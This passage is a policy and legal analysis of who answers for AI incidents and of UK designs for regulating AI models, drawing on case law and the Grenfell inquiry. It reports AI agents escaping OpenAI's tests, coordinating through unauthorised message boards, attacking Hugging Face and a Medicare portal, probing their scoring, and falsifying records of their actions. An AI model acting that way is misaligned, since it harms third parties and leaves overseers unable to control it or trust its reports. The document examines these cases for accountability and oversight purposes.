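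Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The breach took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

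OpenAI caused the breach and should have kept its agent under control, but Services Australia also had some duty to secure an ageing portal. The government's investigation therefore also covers why its own systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

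At that hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised to Parliament's joint select committee on AI; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon said staff had wanted more facts before telling anyone, and had thought of the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company had since reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Public criticism seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct, though no Australian authority had punished it.

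#### Hugging Face

The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises an assessment that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

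METR's assessment explains a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about what people at OpenAI did. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and it did not establish when OpenAI found out. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, says OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The assessment does not settle whether he is right, but if he is, OpenAI has a much weaker excuse.

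Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess the company's models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

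#### Who answered to whom

| Who gave the account | To whom | Date | What that body could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood researchers | Assessment published 26 August 2026 | Publish what they found |
| OpenAI | Hawley's Senate subcommittee | Letter sent 9 September; answers due 1 October | Criticise the company and press for new laws |
| OpenAI | Services Australia | 10 September | Fix the portal and alert other agencies |
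| OpenAI | Australian Parliament's committee on AI | 6 October | Criticise the company and recommend new laws |
| Katy Gallagher, Minister for Government Services | Australian Parliament | Documents released 23 November | Put political pressure on the government |

None of the bodies in the table could fine OpenAI or order it to pay compensation. The European Commission could impose a fine if it opened the investigations that Bloomberg's sources expect and found a breach.

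Both inquiries remain unfinished. Hawley's subcommittee had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. In Australia, a taskforce is reviewing how the government handles AI-related incidents, and forensic investigators are looking for other affected systems (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). At the time of the October hearing, the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. It plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

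### The developer, the operator and the licence-holder

OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so it could not blame another company. In ordinary commercial use, the developer, the operator and the licence-holder may be three different firms.

#### The developer

Under English law, a developer can defend itself more easily after misuse than after loss of control. People are not usually liable in negligence for somebody else's deliberate wrongdoing, even if they could have foreseen it, but there is an exception for those who created the danger. The patient's family would argue that the developer created it by releasing a model that could attack hospitals, and the developer would reply that the thief did. This argument is largely untested.

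If an AI agent escapes human control, there may be no thief to blame, so a civil claim could be simpler. Criminal law is a poor fit because the main hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to a person who intends to get into a computer and knows they have no permission. Engineers who supervised a test badly may not have intended this, and nobody can prosecute the agent.

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation from a manufacturer. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer owes the victim no less if a third party's act contributed to the harm. It is much less clear whether helping a criminal do what he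 asked makes a model "defective". Even if it does, only individuals can claim, so the directive would help the patient's family but not the hospital.

#### The operator

The operator decides what an AI system can access and who monitors it. The operator usually has the records too, so it is the natural party to question first. But those records may be unreliable if an AI system can alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had in places made it look as though they had acted differently than they had. METR considered this small-scale, but an operator should still keep some records where its agents can't change them.

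#### The licence-holder

A licence-holder answers to the licensing authority for meeting the conditions of its licence. If the data-centre owner's only relevant condition is to provide a safety contact, and it has done so, the council has nothing to enforce, however much harm the tenant's model causes.

Complying with the licence does not necessarily protect the owner in court. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that planning permission is not in itself a defence when a neighbour sues for nuisance. American law gives makers of medical devices more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the most demanding form of federal approval blocks many claims for compensation under state law. Most devices reach the market by an easier route that protects their makers much less. A patient's chance of compensation from the maker of an AI device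 could therefore depend on how the regulator approved it.

### The licensing authority

#### Having a decision quashed

In most of the English cases discussed so far, the court either upheld the decision or quashed it. Quashing a decision cancels the permission, and the authority usually has to decide again. It may lawfully reach the same result with better reasons.

This helps someone who wants to stop a project if they act early, since claimants normally have six weeks to challenge a planning permission. The hospital patient's family would almost certainly be too late, because the tenant may not train the model until years after the council decides. Even if the family won, they would get no compensation, because an unlawful decision does not in itself entitle anyone to damages in English law.

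People affected could complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by councils and can recommend a payment, but the council can refuse to pay.

#### Paying damages in England

To get damages for negligence, the family would have to show that the council owed the patient a duty of care. They would probably fail, for reasons the UK Supreme Court set out in *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), often called *N v Poole*.

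In 2006 the council placed a mother and her two sons, one of them severely disabled, next to a family it knew was persistently antisocial. The neighbours threatened and attacked them until they moved in 2011. An independent report for the Home Office criticised the council for using its powers too little. The boys sued, saying that the council's social workers should have protected them. All five judges held that the boys had no arguable claim.

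Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, started from the principle that public bodies owe the same duties in negligence as private people. If you push a stranger into a river, you must pay for the injury, but you generally need not pay if you only fail to pull him out. Lord Reed therefore asked whether the council had made things worse for the boys or had failed to make them better. A public body does not owe a duty of care merely because it has statutory powers or duties it could have used to prevent harm.

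When courts limited claims against public authorities, they used to give reasons such as the worry that the threat of being sued would make officials too cautious. They now put more weight on what Parliament has enacted. If Parliament gave an authority a duty without giving people a right to sue over it, judges are reluctant to add that right.

There are exceptions. A public body may have to protect someone if it:

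- created the danger;
- took on responsibility for protecting that person;
- prevented somebody else from protecting them;
- had a special level of control over the danger;
- had a status that carries an obligation to protect them.

Hospitals and schools take on responsibility when they accept patients and pupils. In *Poole*, by contrast, the social workers' assessments were not a service on which the family could be expected to rely. One official had written that the council was trying to fulfil its "duty of care", but the UK Supreme Court held that this statement did not create a duty.

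The patient's family might argue that the council made things worse, because the tenant could not have used the data centre without planning permission. That argument looks weak after *Poole*. Lord Reed doubted that the council in that case had created the danger, even though it had housed the boys next door to their attackers, and a council that approves a data centre is much further removed from a cyberattack.

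The council would be at more risk if it had assured the hospital that it had checked the tenant's models, and the hospital had relied on this when planning its defences. This is unlikely if the council has published a statement that it did not assess the models.

Two other claims are possible, but both are difficult, and neither fits an honest planning officer who misjudged a model. A court can award damages under the Human Rights Act 1998 if a public authority failed to protect life. In cases about attacks by other people, claimants usually have to show that the authority knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identifiable person or group. The other claim is misfeasance in public office, which an official may commit by knowingly or recklessly abusing her power.

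#### Paying damages in the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable. It exempts "discretionary" functions so that courts do not second-guess public policy through compensation claims. The US Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) sets out how far the exemption covers licensing.

Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in 1979. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving required safety data from the manufacturer, and that another had approved the release of an unsafe batch.

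The court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the exemption covered everything its regulators did. It asked whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether that choice was a judgement about public policy. If the rules forbid an official to issue a licence without certain data, she has no choice, so the exemption does not protect her if she issues one without that data.

The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the Federal Aviation Administration had decided to spot-check aircraft instead of inspecting them all, because it had limited staff. The exemption covered both that decision and the inspectors' judgements about which aircraft to check.

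If the agency had received the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, the answer would depend on whether that conclusion involved policy judgement. The Supreme Court left that question to the trial court. It was deciding only whether the case could continue, so the family had not yet proved any of their allegations. They had already settled a separate lawsuit against the manufacturer.

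Suppose Congress required an agency to receive a developer's cyber-test results before licensing an AI model. If the agency granted a licence without them, *Berkovitz* suggests that the exemption would not protect it, though a victim would still have to show negligence, causation, and that a private person would be liable under state law. If Congress instead told the agency to request whatever tests it thought useful, a decision to request none would be much better protected. Precise rules therefore make it easier to hold a licensing agency liable, which gives an agency worried about claims a reason to prefer vague ones.

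English law is stricter with claimants. If an authority breaks a mandatory rule, a court may quash its decision, but the victim receives no damages unless the statute gives a right to sue or the authority owed a duty of care for some other reason.

### The regulator and the minister

A regulator that another authority relied on may have to answer to Parliament for a mistake, and a court can quash its decisions, but it is much less likely to have to pay damages. According to the judgment in *Poole*, the courts had declined to hold that financial regulators owed investors a duty of care. Britain's financial regulators also have statutory immunity from most damages claims unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights.

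The European Commission has no such blanket immunity. The EU courts can order it to compensate people for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them. But that standard is hard to meet where the Commission has wide discretion, as it does over when to evaluate an AI model.

An advisory body such as the AI Security Institute can fairly be required to explain whether it did its tests well, but not blamed for failing to stop a release it had no power to stop. If it gave a council poor advice, a member of the public would probably have no claim against it. In an earlier case discussed in *Poole*, the House of Lords held that professionals who advised a local authority about children had not taken on responsibility to the children by doing so. Later judges have qualified that decision, but mainly for cases where the professional directly harmed the child.

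Ministers answer for the choices that other bodies can't make, including whether to have a regulator. Bovens describes a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to the voters. Gallagher released the Medicare papers because a senator asked for them, and they exposed delays by officials as well as by OpenAI.

Ministers can also choose to compensate people when nobody can force them to. After London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, an independent investigation found that the Financial Conduct Authority had not supervised the firm effectively. Without a court order, the government then set up a scheme that gave many investors 80% of what they had put in, up to £68,000. Victims of an AI incident might get similar help, but they could not rely on it because it would depend on politics.

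### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. It started in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor and spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding added during a recent refurbishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. The report is probably the most thorough British account of what happens when organisations rely on one another's checks.

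The inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outside wall thought the materials' safety was someone else's responsibility. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor had not properly understood their own duties. The cladding contractor gave little thought to fire because it assumed that others on the project, and finally the council's building inspectors, would make sure the design was safe, which the inspectors failed to do.

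For example, a fire-safety consultancy wrote in a draft that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside of the building, and that a later version would confirm this with an analysis. It never produced the analysis, and nobody on the project insisted on it.

The inquiry found systematic dishonesty by the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, and criticised the bodies that certified the products. It also found that the government department in charge of building rules knew by 2016 that such cladding was dangerous and failed to act. Responsibility was split among several departments and other bodies, and the inquiry recommended putting much of it under one construction regulator and one minister.

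The inquiry explained the disaster, but the Inquiries Act 2005 does not allow it to decide anyone's civil or criminal liability. Hundreds of survivors and bereaved relatives settled compensation claims in 2023, more than a year before the final report.

Similar assumptions could arise with AI. If a council expects the developer to test its models, and the developer expects its customers to add safeguards, both could leave the same thing undone. A promise to test future models is also rather like the consultancy's promise of a later analysis.

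The comparison with Grenfell fails in other respects. The building regulations already required the outside walls to resist the spread of fire, and the council's inspectors had a statutory duty to check. The bodies responsible at Grenfell had clear duties and did not perform them, whereas no body in Britain has a duty to check an AI model before its release. The maker of the cladding panels concealed test results that showed the danger, but even an honest AI developer may have no test that reveals it. Investigators could trace the fire from one kitchen to the cladding, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used or where its developer trained it.

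The Grenfell fire is good evidence that people stop checking when they believe others are doing so, but weaker evidence about what a new AI regulator would achieve, because the tower had plenty of checks on paper.

### Writing down who is responsible

An authority can reduce this confusion by recording who is supposed to control each risk, as the council did in its decision record. Each entry should also name who must report an incident, to whom, and how quickly.

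Such a list might have helped in Australia. On 19 September an adviser to Gallagher asked whether Services Australia had told the AI Safety Institute about the breach. It had not, and the adviser suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Bovens points out that people often change their behaviour because they expect such questions. With a written list, the question would have come up on the first day instead of the ninth.

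A record also weakens the most common excuse at Grenfell, that someone else was responsible. If a developer has signed a commitment to test every model for cyberattack skills, it can hardly claim later that it thought the data-centre owner was doing it. A committee or court knows which firm to question first, and can compare what that firm promised with what it did.

Writing the AI Security Institute's name in a box does not give it the power to stop a release. An entry does not create a right to compensation either, as the official's remark about a "duty of care" in *Poole* showed. The companies can agree by contract who will bear a loss, but the contract does not bind the victim and is worth only what the paying company can afford. A large developer may also use its bargaining power to push the loss onto a small customer.

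In Britain, the entry for model releases would be blank. Parliament can make ministers explain why they left it blank, but under current law a court is very unlikely to hold them liable for the consequences.

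## Proposals to give model-level risk to a regulator

Filling the blank entry for model releases would take an Act of Parliament. Reformers have suggested four main designs:

- a new regulator that deals only with powerful AI models;
- wider powers for existing sector regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority;
- a coordinating body with a duty to find a regulator for every "orphan" risk, meaning a risk that no regulator covers;
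- compulsory audits by private firms, with a public body supervising the auditors.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government has kept its sector-by-sector approach.

### The government's reasons

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the sector approach to MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He thinks the government regulates better when it can name a specific harm. Privacy and equality laws already apply to AI, as they do to older technology. He considers AI more like the internet than a medicine, so he doesn't think it needs approval before release as medicines do. Regulators mostly check compliance afterwards, while the AI Security Institute helps developers reduce risks beforehand.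 He also argued that fixed rules may be a poor fit for a fast-changing technology.

Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who served in the government that devised the approach, made a similar case in June, when he opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). He wants existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

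Looking for gaps one harm at a time has led ministers to act at least once. They noticed that the Online Safety Act might not cover chatbots whose users neither talk to one another nor search the live web, and asked Parliament for powers to bring those chatbots under the Act. But this method depends on somebody noticing a harm, so it suits common harms better than rare and severe ones.

It also leaves nobody looking at AI regulation as a whole. A Commons committee asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation in 2023. Three years later Narayan said he had not seen one, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps of their own. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky AI system before deployment, his main example was the law on automated decisions about people. That law might protect someone whose loan application a computer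 rejects, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that can attack a hospital.

Narayan saw no reason to change the AI Security Institute's design, because he thought no other body in the world had such good access to unreleased models. According to TLT (2026), that access was still a key part of British strategy in August. The access is a reasonable argument for keeping the Institute, but developers and foreign governments can withdraw it, so it is a weak argument for relying on the Institute alone.

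### Why a gap can last when many bodies could act

In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the American law professor Buzbee offers a theory of why legislators and regulators may ignore a problem that most people recognise. He builds on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from adding an animal while all bear the damage. Earlier writers concentrated on the pasture and its users, but Buzbee looks at the many bodies that might regulate those users and argues that having so many encourages inattention.

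Regulators are tempted to do too little. One that takes on a new problem pays for the work, annoys the industry and gets the blame for any failure, while the benefits are spread widely, including to regulators that did nothing. Each can plausibly say that another is better placed to act, and campaigners don't know which one to press.

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026: the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The chair asked whether there were gaps between their remits. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze said none immediately sprang to mind, though he mentioned chatbots and image generators as awkward cases at the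 edge of his remit. Chakrabarti later asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product, and none could. The Information Commissioner's Office came closest, because organisations must consult it about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

This exchange fits Buzbee's theory only in part. The three regulators were not neglecting a power over model releases, because Parliament had never given them one. Any inattention lies with ministers and Parliament, whom the theory also covers. Another, simpler explanation is that ministers have considered regulating models and decided that it would harm growth too much. Their repeated decisions not to legislate support this explanation, although the missing gap analysis suggests inattention.

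The theory is more useful as a warning about reform. If Parliament gave all 13 regulators power over AI models without saying which should act first, each might wait for the others.

### Overlap as insurance

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, defend some overlap between regulators. They dislike calling it "redundant" because two agencies with the same task may have different strengths. In American competition law, for example, the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, while the Federal Trade Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct.

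They list advantages and disadvantages of having several agencies share a field. Agencies may compete to do the job well, bring different expertise, reach compromises and make up for one another's failures. The disadvantages are duplicated work, quarrels over territory, conflicting rules for firms, policies that undermine one another and a drift towards doing nothing. Several agencies are also harder for the public to monitor, though they may monitor each other.

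Food safety in the United States shows the problems with dividing oversight among agencies. Fifteen federal agencies shared responsibility for it, and in 2008 the government's auditors found inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and inefficient use of resources.

The invented figures from the data-centre application illustrate when overlap between regulators is worthwhile. One regulator that catches 80 of 100 dangerous failures misses 20. A second, equally good and fully independent regulator would catch 16 of those, leaving 4. But if each became less careful because the other existed and caught only half of the failures, together they would miss 25, which is worse than one diligent regulator. Each would have to catch about 55% to match that regulator's record.

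Merging agencies into one body does not necessarily solve coordination problems. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined the work of more than 40 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over jurisdiction continued, and argue that mergers often move a coordination problem inside one organisation. Biber (2012), replying to their article, treats the choice between combining and dividing decisions as a permanent problem of government.

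### A dedicated model regulator

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator for AI developers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that this regulator could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. The researchers praised the AI Security Institute's technical skill but said it has no link to regulatory action, so the state can identify a risk without preventing it.

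Ritchie wants a regulator to start by enforcing commitments that developers have already made. Most leading companies have accepted the Seoul principles, and so agreed to identify and manage risks, test models before deployment and tell governments how they had done so. He compares enforcing these commitments with road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

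Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, wants a broader watchdog that would also oversee the public sector's use of AI. The watchdog would have powers to block deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

If Parliament created such a regulator, a council could name it in the entry for model releases. The council could then rely on it much as the government relied on the nuclear regulator at Hinkley Point, provided that the regulator could and would examine the tenant's future models. Parliament would therefore need to give the regulator both the power and the duty to examine every model above some threshold. If it had only the power, the council would be no better placed than an official relying on the European Commission, which chooses when to evaluate a model.

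Clinics and banks would still need their own regulators to check how they used an approved model. The model regulator would not cover models below the threshold or, if its powers began at release, models that developers used only inside their own laboratories. When the government was still promising a bill, it described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness expected this scope to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT.

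#### Small developers and large ones

Whether compliance would crush small developers, as critics often object, depends mainly on the threshold at which the rules apply. Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes, promised binding rules only for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie adds that rules for models could reduce the burden on start-ups that build on someone else's model.

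Choosing the threshold is difficult. A limit based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses small models with dangerous capabilities. An American bill described in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) would instead have the Commerce Department set thresholds based on what models can do. Developers of models above those thresholds would have seven days to report events such as a model resisting shutdown or someone stealing its weights. Capability thresholds target the danger more directly, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and that costs a small developer money even if they don't.

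The opposite worry is capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the firms it supervises. A regulator that oversaw a handful of companies would probably recruit from them and depend on them for technical knowledge. Large developers might also welcome rules that their rivals could not afford to follow. Faegre Drinker reports that the head of Google DeepMind has called for a dedicated oversight body for the most advanced AI. He may well be worried about the risks, but Parliament should be careful about letting such companies write the details.

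To guard against regulatory capture, Open Rights Group proposes a watchdog that is independent of government and industry, adequately funded, and required to answer to Parliament. Freeman and Rossi mention another possible safeguard, dividing authority among several agencies so that an industry has to win over more than one. A single model regulator would lack that protection unless sector regulators kept some power to object.

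#### Keeping testers and enforcers apart

Developers now show their models to the AI Security Institute voluntarily, and they might become more guarded if its findings could lead to a penalty. Ritchie takes this objection seriously, and would keep the Institute separate from the regulator and strictly limit what information the two could share. He also points out that the voluntary system may weaken anyway, because a company that the Institute tells about a new danger could later face a negligence claim for ignoring it.

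His solution would preserve some of the separation that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises. Suppose the AI Security Institute found that a model could help a novice build a weapon, but the rules barred it from telling the regulator. The regulator would have the power to act but would not know that it should. Parliament could allow the AI Security Institute to pass on only its most serious findings and let the regulator demand its own access to models for everything else. Both bodies would then need people who can test leading models, and such people are scarce.

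#### Models developed abroad

A British regulator could not stop American or Chinese developers from training a model in their own countries. It could ban the model's sale in Britain, but that may do little for safety if the harm crosses borders. Some people therefore argue that Britain should remove barriers and secure the best models for its own defence. They say that if someone abroad used AI to start a pandemic, Britain would at least have a capable model to help find a cure.

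Ritchie thinks this argument works where defence is easier than attack, and he doubts that is true of pandemics. Someone making a virus can keep trying until one works, while a delayed vaccine comes too late for many people. He also notes that many harms are local. If a chatbot talks to children about sex, Britain can keep it off its own market whatever the United States decides.

Events in June 2026 also weakened the argument for staying unregulated to protect access to models, because British users lost access even though Britain had no model regulator. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody until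 the US government lifted the controls on 1 July.

The order was an export control, not a system for deciding whether models are safe, but it showed how quickly a government can act when it has power over the developer. Britain's position is weaker. The Commons science committee warned in July that the country may be unable to count even on its allies for access to models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* (2026). If a British regulator threatened to ban a model, the developer or its government might therefore be quite willing to withdraw it. The University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of depending on commercial contracts.

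Foreign development matters less for a data centre in England, because Parliament could place duties on both the tenant training a model there and the company that runs the machines.

### Wider powers for existing regulators

Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the Financial Conduct Authority, has suggested a first step towards this second design. He recommended that the Authority review the general-purpose models outside its remit, then decide within three to six months whether to change what it regulates. The Next Web reports that he also raised the possibility of powers to make firms explain how their models reach decisions, to audit algorithms for fairness and to fine firms whose systems harm consumers. He said more than a quarter of British consumers already trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice.

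The main argument for this design is that it can preserve sector knowledge. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee that the tax authority had tried to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic, across a land border, so the data did not show their return. An expert in AI models might never have thought of that. Parliament would keep this knowledge if it left the sector regulators in place beside a dedicated model regulator, but might lose it if it created a single regulator for all AI.

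Stephenson's first request was for money. Her commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, though she expected a small rise in the coming year. Ofcom is better off, with about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. A new power would be much more useful to Ofcom than to a regulator that could not afford the staff to use it.

Under this design, a medical-device regulator could demand test results from the developer of the clinic assistant's model, and a bank could not avoid a question by saying its supplier refused to answer. Licensing authorities could rely on each regulator for harm within its sector. A council approving a data centre would gain much less, because models trained there might be used in any sector or in none. Nobody would be responsible for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release at all, or for preventing it from escaping a laboratory.

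Small developers might also fare worse than under a single model regulator. A company that sold the same model to hospitals, banks and schools could face three sets of tests. The regulators could reduce testing costs by accepting one another's results, but they would lose some of the protection of independent checks.

Parliament could avoid most of these problems by choosing one existing regulator to supervise all powerful models. The American bill gives the Commerce Department a similar role. This would save some of the expense of setting up a new body, but the chosen regulator would bring its old priorities. A communications regulator might see AI mainly as a source of harmful content, and a financial regulator might see it mainly as a threat to banks.

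### A coordinating body

At the February hearing, Breeze and Stephenson both called the choice between a coordinating body and a single "super-regulator" a live debate. Breeze said that *if* there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators and support them in working together, and accepted that there might be gaps. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body, but their statements in the transcript are more cautious. Regulators have an interest in the outcome, since a powerful new body could take over some of their work.

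Four UK regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which began in 2020. It has produced shared research and set up joint teams, but it can't give its members powers that Parliament hasn't given them.

Lord Holmes of Richmond has made a stronger proposal in a private member's bill, for an AI Authority that would monitor how well the whole regulatory framework works (Holmes, 2025). It would also analyse gaps in regulators' responsibilities, an exercise MPs asked for in 2023.

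An analysis of gaps would help only if somebody had to act on it. Freeman and Rossi describe a range of ways a legislature can get agencies to coordinate. The weakest laws allow one agency to consult another. Stronger laws require it to consult, or to reply publicly to the other agency's comments. The strongest prevent it from acting unless the other agency agrees. By analogy, a coordinating body that could only recommend would be near the weak end of this range, while one with a duty to assign orphan risks would need the power to choose a regulator and make it accept them.

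The licensing authority could then ask the coordinating body who was responsible for a model. In the worked application, the body might have 28 days to tell the council which regulator was responsible for the tenant's models, or to state formally that none had the necessary powers. The second answer would not immediately improve safety, but the body giving it would have a duty to take the matter further. Under Buzbee's theory, this is the most valuable part of the design, because no regulator could keep assuming that someone else was responsible.

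Assigning a risk to a regulator does not give it the power to control that risk. If the coordinating body made Ofcom responsible for models escaping from laboratories, Ofcom would still have no right to enter the laboratory or stop the test. Parliament would have to either let the body transfer suitable powers or pass a new law each time a power was missing. This design attracts less opposition partly because developers' costs would rise little until a regulator received a new power.

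### Required private audits

A government that could not recruit enough experts might make developers pay private auditors. A public body would approve the auditors, set the standard and decide what happened when a model failed. Holmes's bill proposes a version of this, with the AI Authority accrediting independent auditors. The White House accord also includes outside auditors, but only as a voluntary promise.

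A licensing authority could rely on an audit certificate if the law stopped developers from releasing models that failed the audit. Without that rule, the certificate would be evidence only about the dangers the auditor had tested.

The science limits what any auditor can promise. An earlier study by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that tests of models can be useful but cannot by themselves establish that products built on the models are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. At Narayan's hearing, Dame Chi Onwurah cited a December 2025 report from the AI Security Institute in which testers had got round the safeguards of every system they tried. If an auditor had required safeguards that testers could not get round, none of those systems would have passed. A looser standard would require a decision about how much failure is acceptable, which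 a public body should make.

Auditors may favour the developers they audit, because the developers pay them and could choose more lenient auditors the next year. The Grenfell inquiry criticised the bodies that certified the cladding products. The supervising body could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on developers and repeating some of the tests.

Audits can also be hard on small developers, because much of the cost is fixed. A £500,000 audit would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a developer that earned £500 million a year, but 25% for one that earned £2 million. A threshold that exempted small developers would help, as it would with a dedicated regulator. Foreign developers can also be difficult to audit, because an auditor needs deep access to a model and a foreign government might forbid it.

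### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Who would hold the power | What a licensing authority could rely on | Gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated model regulator | A new public body | Its decisions on models above the threshold | How firms use approved models; smaller models; training abroad |
| Wider sector powers | Each existing regulator, within its field | Control of harm within that sector | Release and internal use of models; harm outside every sector |
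| Coordinating body | The coordinating body assigns risks; other regulators control them | A clear answer about who is responsible | Any risk for which no regulator has powers |
| Required private audits | A supervising body, using private auditors' findings | A certificate for the dangers tested, if a failed audit blocks release | Dangers that tests miss; everything, if failure has no consequence |

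Parliament could combine these designs. A model regulator could use private audits to help decide whether models can be released, while sector regulators continued to supervise banks and clinics. Some of their responsibilities would deliberately overlap, so Parliament would have to specify in law what happens when two regulators examine the same model.

Suppose the device regulator discovers that the clinic assistant tries to get round its restrictions, and suspects that the underlying model is at fault. The device regulator can refuse only the device, so Parliament could require it to report this to the model regulator. The model regulator could then be required to reply publicly within a fixed time, and to give its reasons if it disagrees.
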